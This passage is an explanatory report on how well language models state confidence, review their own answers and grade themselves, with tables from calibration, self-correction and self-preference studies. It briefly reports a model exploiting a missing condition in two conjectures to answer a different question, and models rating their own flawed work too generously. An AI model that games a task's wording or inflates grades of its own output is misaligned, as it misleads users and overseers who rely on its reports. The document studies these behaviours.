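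The AUROC is also less certain than it looks because it is based on only seven errors. Each error appears in a seventh of the pairs of right and wrong answers that the AUROC compares, so a single error at high confidence instead of low could have reduced it by up to 0.14. The errors came from at most six patients, because the model was given each case three times.

*Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional*, a preprint from May 2026, makes it possible to compare the two tests directly. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) reports how GPT-4.1 nano and the much stronger GPT-5.5 performed on 1,373 MetaMedQA questions, and Nazzal ran both models on the diagnostic cases:

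| Model | Test | Accuracy | Average confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | Diagnostic cases | 93.5% | 78.4% | 0.876 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | MetaMedQA | 56.4% | 79.7% | 0.582 |
| GPT-5.5 | Diagnostic cases | 100% | 78.6% | undefined |
| GPT-5.5 | MetaMedQA | 84.9% | 91.2% | 0.819 |

GPT-4.1 nano was almost equally confident on the two tests, but its accuracy was 37 points lower on MetaMedQA. It was underconfident by 15 points on the other test and overconfident by 23 on MetaMedQA. GPT-5.5 shifted in the same direction, from underconfident by 21 points to overconfident by 6. A user therefore cannot work out a correction to a model's confidence on one kind of question and rely on it for another.

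Boie and colleagues equate an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.10 with at least one confidently wrong recommendation in ten. This is true only when a model is overconfident, because ECE also counts underconfidence. GPT-5.5, for example, made no errors on the diagnostic cases, but its confidence was 21 points below its accuracy.

The difference in AUROC has a partly mechanical explanation. Suppose a model answers 100 hard questions, gets 50 right and states 60% confidence every time. Its AUROC is 0.5. Now add 100 easy questions, which it answers correctly at 90% confidence. There are 150 right answers and 50 wrong ones, or 7,500 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 5,000 of these, and the other 2,500 are ties, so

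$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{5{,}000 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 2{,}500}{7{,}500} = 0.83.$$

Half of Nazzal's 108 trials had strong evidence for one diagnosis, and GPT-4.1 nano got all of them right with relatively high confidence. Its confidence indicates only whether a question is easy or hard, not which of its answers to the hard questions are correct.

Nazzal tried to separate the two abilities by adjusting for the strength of the evidence, the quality of the information and the wording of the prompt. Confidence was still about 5 points higher for right answers. This is some evidence of real self-knowledge, but all the errors were in two of the twelve groups, so the data gave little basis for the adjustment.

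The tests also measure different abilities. In Nazzal's cases, the text gives the reasons for doubt, such as a missing memory test or weak evidence. A MetaMedQA question with its right answer removed contains no such clue. One of the remaining options always fits best, and a model needs enough medical knowledge to detect that even this one is wrong. GPT-4.1 nano recognised only 19.1% of the questions with a missing answer and 25.9% of the unanswerable ones. GPT-5.5 recognised 67.8% and 56.2%, and its wrong answers still had high average confidence.

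Griot and colleagues and Nazzal can therefore both be right about what they measured. Small models adjust their confidence to the evidence they are given, but they are poor at detecting when they lack the knowledge to answer. The progress from GPT-4.1 nano to GPT-5.5 suggests that newer models are better at this but still far from reliable. The 2025 review *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* had already attributed part of the conflict in this literature to studies measuring confidence in different ways.

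Nazzal also compared AUROC across models and concluded that stronger models do not necessarily discriminate better. AUROC was 0.919 for GPT-5, 0.786 for GPT-4.1 mini and 0.644 for GPT-5 nano. But GPT-5 made only six errors and GPT-4.1 mini only four, too few to rank the two reliably. GPT-5 nano made 31 errors, enough to show that its discrimination was weak on this test.

Other work finds that models handle new or conflicting clinical information badly. In a script concordance test, a doctor forms a hypothesis about a patient and then judges how a new finding affects it. AusDoc's *AI can’t beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* describes a US-led study in which models often did worse than senior residents on these tests because they were overconfident.

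### Predicting the results of experiments

Models can draw on textbooks to answer medical questions, but *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models to predict the results of real experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. Experts wrote the 405 questions from papers that first appeared after March 2025, and the models had no web search, so they had to reason their way to the result. One question asked which protective chemical would let the most larvae of a marine worm survive freezing, and the correct answer was that all the chemicals worked equally well.

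With each prediction, the model rated its confidence, the difficulty of the question, and feasibility from 1 to 5. Feasibility means how well anyone could predict the result from the description without running the experiment. A second group of experts, most of them with doctorates, answered questions in their own subfields and gave ratings on the same three scales.

The models got 14% to 26% of the questions right and the experts about 20%, but the experts' ratings predicted their accuracy much better. Experts were right on about 5% of the questions they rated as impossible to predict and about 80% of those they rated as very feasible. Models were right about 20% of the time whichever rating they gave, even when they expressed high confidence.

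Sehwag and colleagues describe this as a failure of calibration, but ratings from 1 to 5 are not probabilities, so the test is better evidence about discrimination. The models' high ratings were also overconfident on any reasonable reading, since the answers that received them were wrong four times out of five.

Sehwag and colleagues found that the models did better on the questions that experts considered feasible. Some questions were therefore more predictable for the models than others, so equal difficulty cannot explain why the models' own ratings failed to reflect those differences.

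Adding background facts chosen by experts raised the models' accuracy by about 3 points on average, but their confidence stayed roughly the same. A language model classified 44% of the wrong answers as showing false certainty, meaning high confidence in a wrong prediction.

The experts' 80% applies to a small part of the test. If a share $s$ of the questions had the top feasibility rating, and experts got at least 5% of the others right, their overall accuracy of about 20% requires

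$$0.80s + 0.05(1-s) \le 0.20 \quad\Rightarrow\quad s \le 0.20.$$

At most about one question in five was therefore in the group that experts predicted well. Some of the pattern could also come from experts who already knew a result and so rated it easy to predict. Even so, an expert who recommends running the experiment on four questions out of five and is usually right on the rest is a much better adviser than a model with the same overall accuracy but uninformative ratings.

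The newest models in the study, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, date from late 2025.

### Open conjectures in geometric analysis

A more recent study found useful discrimination but very poor calibration. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on open problems in geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study curved shapes. On 12 August 2026, the model listed 100 conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving, and gave a probability for each. By 1 September it had attempted all of them, using web search, computing tools and several copies of itself running in parallel.

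These probabilities are forecasts made before an attempt, like the P(IK) estimates in the early Anthropic study, rather than judgments of a finished answer. The proof checker Lean verified the successful proofs and counterexamples, so the outcomes do not depend on anyone's opinion of the reasoning.

The main analysis excludes 13 of the 100 problems. Eight had been solved before the forecasts, two of them by the model while it compiled the list. Two others were missing a condition in their wording, and the model exploited the omission to answer a different question from the one intended. The remaining three did not state a clear true-or-false question.

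The model solved 9 of the other 87 problems (10.3%). Its average stated chance of success was 61.7%, which would have meant solving about 54.

| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0% |

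The model was overconfident in every confidence band, and the ECE was 0.513. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% for every problem. A forecaster who knew the overall success rate in advance and stated 10% for every problem would have scored 0.093.

The order of the forecasts was more useful, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave a chance of 75% or more (23.5%), and 5 of the other 70 (7.1%). A mathematician with time for only 17 problems would have done better with the ones the model rated most likely to be solved than with a random selection, which would yield about two solutions on average.

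Nine successes are too few to be sure of this. If they had been spread randomly among the 87 problems, 4 or more would have been in the top 17 about 7% of the time. The successes were also not independent, because one argument solved two related problems and another solved three. The AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.72 under all of the researchers' rules for which problems to count, so the exclusions did not create the pattern.

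The largest limitation is that the model chose the problems itself. Suppose a model rates 1,000 problems, of which 100 really have a 60% chance of success and 900 have a 5% chance, and it puts 90% of each group in the right category. It will rate 90 of the good problems and 90 of the bad ones at 60%. If it then attempts only those 180, it can expect to solve

$$90\times 0.60 + 90\times 0.05 = 58.5,$$

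which is 32.5% of them, although nine in ten of its ratings were right. Choosing the most promising problems also selects the ones whose prospects the model has overestimated. Its forecasts for a list drawn up by someone else might have been less inflated, and problems it rated below 50% never entered the test.

Selection gives users little reason to discount the result, however, because anyone who asks an assistant which problems to work on gets a list selected in the same way. Selection may also have made discrimination look worse than it is, because it left out the problems that the model considered hopeless.

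Khaitan and colleagues found that the model often mistook a plausible reduction of a problem for a proof. It gave its highest forecast, 90%, to a problem about minimal surfaces, then reduced it to inequalities that it could not prove. Its overconfidence before the attempts wasted time and computing power, but it did not claim to have solved the 75 problems that remained open afterwards.

### Stated confidence on general questions

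Low calibration error and good discrimination can occur together, at least on multiple-choice questions designed to test for them. In July 2026, ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models 200 unpublished questions, three times each. Fifty were about physical situations, 50 needed precise calculation and 50 asked for a specific word in a well-known text. The last 50 could be answered only by someone who had been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. One volunteer answered the same questions with internet access and a minute for each.

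The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, and it also depends on accuracy. A useful comparison is the score of a model that always states its own overall accuracy, $a$. Such a model is right a share $a$ of the time, so its score is

$$a(1-a)^2 + (1-a)a^2 = a(1-a).$$

If a model's actual score is lower, its confidence contains information about which answers are right. The table adds this comparison to some of the published results:

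| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | $a(1-a)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 (standard effort) | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.110 | 0.183 | 0.207 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
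| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the same Brier score, but accuracy contributed more to Gemini's score and stated confidence contributed more to Claude's. Confidence improved the human volunteer's score more than any model's. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored no better than it would have by stating 69% confidence every time, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored much worse than it would have by always stating 55%.

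Five of the 15 models also scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for random guesses at 25% confidence. A model that was right 69% of the time and always gave 69% as its confidence would also score worse than this, because random guesses are mostly wrong and the low confidence keeps their penalty small. The comparison with $a(1-a)$ is fairer to a model that does better than guessing.

Larger models generally scored better than smaller ones of the same generation, but newer models did not always score better than older ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than both Gemini 2.5 models in the study.

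The mix of questions made discrimination easier, as it did in Nazzal's test. A model can recognise from the wording alone that it cannot know the colour of a kiosk, and most models answered such questions with about 25% confidence. The wording of a question about preventive medicine or superconductors gives no such clue. Good scores here show that some models can state sensible probabilities when the reason for doubt is obvious, but patients and engineers also need sensible probabilities when it is not.

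### How often models guess

Most users never ask an assistant for its confidence as a percentage, so they need it to decline to answer when it doesn't know. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and the sciences. The company released a revised version in October 2026 without the questions that had become too easy.

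The test's "hallucination rate" is narrower than its name suggests. It is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not get right:

$$h = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}.$$

The rate measures how often a model gave a wrong answer when it did not have the right one. GPT-6.2 Astra, the model covered in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), had a rate of 59% in November 2026. The lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is 4%, shared by Gemini 4 Argon at high effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort.

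The two most accurate models on the test, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, both guess on more than half of the questions they do not get right, so knowing more does not necessarily make a model guess less. Fable has the highest accuracy, at 79%. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67, so it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly. Dividing that by the 21% it does not get right gives a hallucination rate of about 57%.

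A reader is usually more interested in a different figure, the chance that an answer is wrong given that the model has answered. If $a$ is accuracy, and partly right answers are few enough to ignore, this is

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{answered}) = \frac{h(1-a)}{a + h(1-a)}.$$

About 13% of the answers Claude Fable 5.2 gives are wrong. For Gemini 4 Argon, the share would be below 4% even if the model got only half the questions right. But a low hallucination rate does not by itself make a model's answers reliable. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. If a model like this knew 10% of the answers, about 42% of the answers it gave would be wrong, because it would give so few correct ones.

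Leading models guess less than they did a year ago. When the test came out in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one (Artificial Analysis, 2025). In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the hallucination rate on the older set of questions fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. The 59% rate for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from the harder set, so it does not show that the newer model guesses more.

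Developers publish hallucination rates that measure something different from Artificial Analysis' figure of the same name. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and, later the same day, 2%. Someone who read only the announcement might conclude that the model almost never makes things up. Artificial Analysis' figure for the model was 51%, meaning that it gave wrong answers to about half of the hard factual questions it could not answer correctly.

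## What happens when a model reviews or grades its own answer

When a user asks a model to check its answer, the model gets no new facts unless it can search the web or run code. But it has a finished answer to work from, so it can compare the last line of a calculation with the first. Writing a review also lets it do more computation on the problem.

The wording of the request can also distort the result. Models tend to be more confident in an answer presented as their own, which is called ownership bias. But the word "check" suggests there is a mistake, so the model may change a right answer. A model writes a grade out of ten the same way it writes a stated percentage, with no set standard for what a 7 means.

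### The arguments for and against self-review

Some problems are hard to solve but easy to check. A logic puzzle with 20 statements, each either true or false, has about a million (2²⁰) possible solutions. Finding one that meets every condition can take a long search, but checking a proposed solution only means going through the conditions once. *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch* (2025) assumes that language models also find checking easier than solving. It argues that checking even a wrong answer is useful, because the model writes out the conditions that the answer violates, and its later words depend on what it has written.

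Many specialist questions do not list the conditions a correct answer must meet. A question about a drug's dose does not contain the right dose, so a reviewer has to know the dose to check the answer. A model reviewing its own answer may lack the same knowledge it lacked when it answered.

In the wing calculation from earlier, a model that checks $2\pi \times 0.0873$ gets 0.55 again and finds nothing wrong. To catch the error, it has to recall that the lift of a real wing depends on its aspect ratio, and a model that had recalled this would probably have used the right formula to begin with. Self-review can still succeed, because what a model recalls depends partly on the prompt. For instance, asking which given values the answer did not use might bring up the aspect ratio.

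### What an approval is worth

A review is useful to a non-expert if approved answers are right more often than answers in general. Let $a$ be the share of answers that are right, $w$ the share of wrong answers that the reviewer flags, and $r$ the share of right answers that it flags by mistake. Then

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{approved}) = \frac{a(1-r)}{a(1-r) + (1-a)(1-w)}.$$

The table applies this to 1,000 answers, of which 700 are right. The weak reviewer flags 20% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. The strong reviewer flags 80% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones.

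| | Weak reviewer | Strong reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers approved | 630 | 665 |
| Wrong answers approved | 240 | 60 |
| Chance that an approved answer is right | 72% | 92% |
| Chance that a flagged answer is wrong | 46% | 87% |
| Correct verdicts | 690 | 905 |

The weak reviewer's approval raises the chance that an answer is right by only about 2 percentage points, from the 70% that a user could have assumed without any review. Its warnings are also unreliable, since more than half of the answers it flags are right. Even if it flagged none of the right answers, an approved answer would have only a 74% chance of being right, because the reviewer would still approve 240 wrong answers.

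Accuracy is a misleading measure of a reviewer. The weak reviewer gives 690 correct verdicts, but one that approved every answer would give 700 without helping the user tell right answers from wrong ones. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses "verifier gain", the chance that an approved answer is right minus the share of all answers that are right. The gain is 2 percentage points for the weak reviewer and 22 for the strong one. In the paper's experiments, verifier gain predicted how much accuracy improved when a model kept answering until a reviewer approved.

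### Whether models judge better than they answer

Lu and colleagues measured the gain from having models review answers, using 37 open models and nine tests. The gain was smallest when models reviewed their own answers and largest when they reviewed answers from a different family of models. More accurate models did not gain more from self-review, and they tended to approve a larger share of their own wrong answers.

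Reviews helped more with Sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics than with science and general knowledge questions, where checking an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as giving it. Many questions about medicine or materials belong to the second group.

Models can misjudge their own answers even when they have the facts they need. *Can LLMs Judge Better Than They Generate?* (Bandyopadhyay, 2026) tested two models on questions that came with a passage containing the necessary facts. Each model answered and then judged its own answer. The models were more accurate at answering than at judging on three of the four tests. The exception was MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts.

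If a model answers 80% of questions correctly and approves all its answers, 80% of its verdicts are correct. A model whose verdicts are less accurate than its answers would therefore have judged more accurately by approving everything. Its approvals may still provide a little information, like those of the weak reviewer above.

Bandyopadhyay also examined the models' attention, which determines how much each part of a text influences the next token. The models' attention to the passage was three to five times lower while judging than while answering, and they barely attended to the answer they were judging. Further training on answering made them approve too many answers, and further training on judging made their own answers worse.

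*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports a similar gap on multiple-choice questions, programming and multi-step problems. Models were better at accepting right solutions than at rejecting wrong ones, and they often missed a small error in an otherwise correct solution. Many of the specialist errors described earlier are of this kind. Models judged solutions more accurately when they were given explicit criteria.

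Judging an answer can be easier for a model than producing one. In *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, Sieker and Zarrieß found that many models were much better at judging whether a remark suited its context than at producing a suitable one. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues found only a weak correlation across 21 tasks between the ability to answer and the ability to judge. A model's good results in a field are therefore weak evidence that it can check answers there.

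In advanced mathematics, leading models seem to check solutions better than they write them. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solved mathematical olympiad problems, and human experts marked each of the 1,860 steps. The models then marked their own solutions. On most problems, they judged a larger share of steps accurately than they had got right. Approving every step would have made the two shares equal, so these models detected some of their own errors.

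The published scores imply that the weaker reviewers, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, both accepted more than 97% of the correct steps but caught only 44% and 14% of the wrong ones, respectively. GPT-5 caught at least 79%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both missed errors most often in Gemini's solutions, so Gemini may have missed its own errors because they were harder to see, rather than because it was lenient towards itself.

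More reasoning improved the checking. The open model gpt-oss-20b scored 71 on a 100-point measure of step checking at its highest reasoning setting and 60 at its lowest. Taking a majority vote among up to 16 quick checks barely helped. A user may therefore get a better review by asking for one careful check than by asking "are you sure?" several times.

A model that reconsiders its review can also become more accurate without catching more errors. In *LUCID* (2026), GPT-5-mini's accuracy at judging whether reasoning steps were sound rose from 79.0% to 85.7% after it reconsidered its verdicts. The figures imply that about 84 of the 1,000 steps were unsound, and that the model caught 18 of these at first and 17 after reconsidering. Accuracy rose only because false alarms fell from 144 to 76. A model that approved every step would have been about 92% accurate.

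### Self-correction before and after reasoning models

In self-correction, the model also replaces the answers it finds fault with, so a review can make answers worse as well as better. An influential paper by Huang and colleagues (2023), *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, reported that models often failed to improve their reasoning without outside feedback. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) summarises that finding more strongly, as a tendency for answers to get worse.

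In some earlier studies that reported successful self-correction, the researchers used the correct answers, which a user would not have, to decide when the model should try again. The model therefore never had a chance to change a right answer to a wrong one. *The Calibration Floor* describes another way self-correction can seem to work when it hasn't. A marking program may fail to find the final answer in the model's text if the model ran out of space or ignored the required format. If the model states the same correct answer more clearly the second time, the program counts this as a correction.

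Later results depend heavily on the task. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five models to revise their answers without outside feedback. The table compares results on logic puzzles with results on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning. The last two columns show how many of every 100 exam answers changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong after revision.

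| Model | Logic puzzles | Expert exam | Wrong → right | Right → wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2512 | 35% → 65% | 9.5% → 12.5% | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% → 94% | 11.0% → 13.5% | 11.0 | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 79% → 93% | 13.5% → 20.0% | 15.0 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 61% → 83% | 16.5% → 23.5% | 15.5 | 8.5 |
| Gemini Pro | 97% → 100% | 34.2% → 35.4% | 10.6 | 9.3 |

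The Gemini Pro results come from Gemini 3 Pro Preview for the puzzles and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro for the exam.

On the puzzles, revision removed about two-thirds of the errors on average and changed at most 2 answers in 100 from right to wrong. On the exam, every model's score rose, but the gain was statistically significant only for DeepSeek and Gemini Flash Lite. Claude Haiku 4.5 first got 11 of every 100 questions right, then changed 8 or 9 of those answers to wrong ones. Of the Gemini 2.5 Pro revisions that changed whether an answer was right, only 53% were corrections.

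Even the significant gains may not show that the models found their errors. With five options per question, random guessing would score 20%, so a model that started at 13.5% could improve by choosing again at random. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, Stav and colleagues found larger gains on tasks that are easier to verify, as the argument for self-review predicts. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent gain from self-correction in materials science.

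Reasoning models check their work before the user sees an answer. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" and "that's wrong" in 96% of answers from the Qwen3 family and 73% from DeepSeek-R1 models, but in only 1–2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Asking the newer models to check again brought almost no gain. Reasoning training had made them better at solving problems but also more likely to approve their own wrong answers.

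In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), researchers inserted errors partway through models' reasoning. Even models without reasoning training had some ability to notice the errors or work around them. An inserted error is probably easier to catch than a natural one, because it conflicts with what the model would have written.

A reasoning model can still benefit from revising its answer in a separate step. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026), Phi-4-reasoning's accuracy on questions about correlation and cause rose from 74% to 78% after revision, though the study does not treat the gain as statistically established. Stronger models generally seem to benefit less. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites research by Li (2026) in which weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors than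 stronger ones did. A strong model's remaining errors tend to be more fundamental, and another review is less likely to reveal them.

### How researchers measure self-preference

A model that grades its own answer may also rate it more highly than it deserves, a tendency called self-preference. This is hard to measure because a model that writes the best answers should rank its own first.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, get around this by keeping the answer fixed and changing the judge. Eight models answered 620 questions that US physicians had asked at work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question from first to eighth, without seeing which model had written them. For model $j$, the answer rank bias on a question is

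$$D_j = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{k \neq j} r_{kj} - r_{jj},$$

where $r_{kj}$ is the place that judge $k$ gives to model $j$'s answer. If the seven other judges place an answer fourth on average and its own model places it second, the bias is +2.

All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. The table gives the average place of each model's answers, calculated from the published rankings. The last column shows how much higher or lower each model marked its own answers than the other judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5.

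| Model | Place given by other judges | Place given by itself | Answer rank bias | Difference in marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | +2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.7 | 1.4 | +2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | +1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | +0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | +0.73 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | +0.68 | +0.55 |
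| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | +0.65 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | +0.32 | 0.00 |

A model whose answers already rank near the top can show only a small bias on this measure. The other judges placed Claude Opus 5 second on average, so its bias could not exceed about one place, and it was close to that limit. Its small bias is therefore not good evidence that it judges itself more fairly than the GPT models do.

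A model can give its own answers lower marks than other judges do and still rank them higher. GPT-5.6 Terra did this, ranking its own answers more than two places higher than the other judges did. This can happen if a model marks every answer strictly but marks its own less strictly than the rest. A user who asks a model for a mark out of ten on a single answer sees only that mark, and cannot tell how the model would have marked a better or worse answer.

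The judges still favored their own answers when the researchers changed the conditions. The bias was +1.26 places on a sample of 100 questions when the judges received no grading criteria. On a separate sample of 200 questions, revealing the models' names reduced it slightly, from +1.24 to +1.15. The judges therefore did not need to know which answer was theirs to favor it, and may have responded to a familiar style or choice of evidence. The bias ranged from +0.91 in radiology to +1.54 in family medicine, but chance could explain this difference.

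Conversation length made no clear difference overall either. In 200 simulated consultations, the average bias was +0.57 places when judges saw two turns, +0.53 with four, +0.62 with six and +0.61 with eight. Individual models varied more. GPT-5.6 Sol's bias rose from +0.77 at two turns to +1.20 at eight, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from +1.05 to +0.65.

Every kind of judge ranked longer answers higher. On the physicians' questions, an answer twice as long ranked about 1.3 places higher. A model's preference for its own answers was smaller for answers that were longer than usual, but in the consultations it was larger for longer answers, so length does not explain this preference in any simple way.

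Ansari and colleagues compared the models only with one another, because physicians had not finished reviewing the answers. The bias shows that a model ranks its own answers higher than the other models do, but it does not prove that the other models are right. A model that gives more weight to warnings about side effects, for example, would put more of them in its answers and also rank such answers higher.

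### Grading against a list of criteria

Yes-or-no criteria leave less room for taste. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested 12 models that graded answers against such criteria. On two of the three tests, a program could check whether an answer met each criterion, so the researchers knew when a grader was wrong. For each grader, they calculated the share of unmet criteria that it wrongly marked as met in its own answers, then divided this by the same share for answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

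In one of these tests, the graders judged whether computer programs would pass particular checks. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time overall, but it was 20 times as likely to mark a failed check as passed when it had written the program itself as when an unrelated model had. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the task was to follow simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, most ratios were slightly above 1, but only two differed significantly from 1.

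GPT-5 wrote better programs than most of the other models, so its remaining errors may have been harder to spot. Among programs of similar difficulty, its ratio was lower, between 7 and 15, but still far above 1. This control does not rule out the possibility that GPT-5 misunderstood a task when it wrote the program and again when it graded it. It would then approve its own mistake without any preference for its own work, as expected from the argument against self-review.

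The third test, HealthBench, has 5,000 medical conversations and more than 48,000 criteria for grading answers. No program can decide whether an answer meets these criteria, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five models as the standard. They adjusted for each grader's general strictness and found that GPT-5 gave itself nearly 5 extra points out of 100, and the small model Gemma 3 4B gave itself almost 11. Such differences could change which of two leading models ranks higher.

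Five of the 12 graders had self-preference ratios below 1 on HealthBench, including both Llama models and both Claude models. Some of these were also among the five models used to set the standard, which makes their self-preference look smaller than it is. Self-preference was stronger for criteria that describe a fault and for those about communication and referral to emergency care, where a patient would particularly need an independent judgment.

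### How much self-preference is really uncertainty

Many earlier studies counted how often a model chose its own answer over a better one from another model. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that this count includes ordinary mistakes. A model that could not answer a question often cannot recognise the right answer either, so it will sometimes choose a wrong answer regardless of which model wrote it.

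Researchers added a control to four studies from 2024 and 2025. Whenever a judge's own answer had lost to a better one, they replaced it with another model's losing answer and asked the judge to choose again. On general knowledge questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.5% and other models' wrong answers about 35.2%, so nearly all of its apparent preference for its own answers was uncertainty. Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers 62% and other models' about 43%, which leaves a real preference of about 19 percentage points.

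Across all the experiments, the control removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference. The reduction was almost total in mathematics but only about two-thirds on questions about truthfulness. When GPT-4 judged news summaries, it even chose its own inferior summaries less often than other models' inferior ones. The judges were mostly models from 2024 or earlier, and the remaining self-preference was often stronger in larger judges.

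The more recent medical results are harder to explain by uncertainty. A judge that ranked eight answers at random would place its own at 4.5 on average. Some randomness would give the Qwen models a positive bias, because the other judges placed their answers near the bottom. But it would give Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra a negative bias, because the other judges ranked their answers better than 4.5. Fully random ranking would give GPT-5.6 Sol a bias of only about 0.2 instead of 2.9.

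Self-preference can also be absent when an answer is easy to check. *LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found none in a task where models had to answer a question by copying text from a passage.

Some models favour other models' answers over their own. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models judge pairs of answers of about equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the 20, scored every answer from 0 to 10, and a pair counted as equal if the average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and its choice counted only if it picked the same answer both times. The researchers compared how often a judge picked its own answer with how often it picked a given answer when both came from other models.

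Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed little difference. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a comparison figure of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19%, against 42%. These results depend on two scoring models, whose scores agreed only moderately. On deliberately difficult pairs, human experts agreed with the scoring models about 80% of the time on whether two answers were equally good.

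The direction of the bias can also change with the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded itself too harshly in this study, showed no clear bias on HealthBench, and graded its own code too generously. A user therefore cannot correct a model's self-grade by adding or subtracting a fixed amount, even if studies of that model exist.

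## Contradictions and confidence over several turns

When a user asks a follow-up question, the software usually gives the model the whole conversation so far, and the model continues the text. Its earlier answers are part of that text, so it can build on them, repeat their mistakes or overlook them. It can also contradict them as confidently as it first stated them.

In the following invented conversation, a user is designing a small aircraft. At turn 1, the user asks for the lift coefficient of a wing with an aspect ratio of 6 at an angle of 5 degrees. The assistant allows for the wing's limited span and answers 0.41. At turn 2 it gives the dynamic pressure at 40 metres per second, 980 pascals, and at turn 3 the weight of a 120-kilogram aircraft, 1,177 newtons. At turn 4, the user asks how large the wing must be to carry that weight at the same angle. The assistant replies, "With a lift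 coefficient of 0.55, you need 2.2 square metres." The coefficient from turn 1 would have led to a larger wing. The area $A$ is the weight divided by the dynamic pressure and the lift coefficient:

$$A = \frac{1{,}177}{980 \times 0.41} \approx 2.9\ \text{m}^2.$$

Each reply reads well on its own, and the arithmetic at turn 4 is correct. The user can notice the problem only by comparing turn 4 with turn 1.

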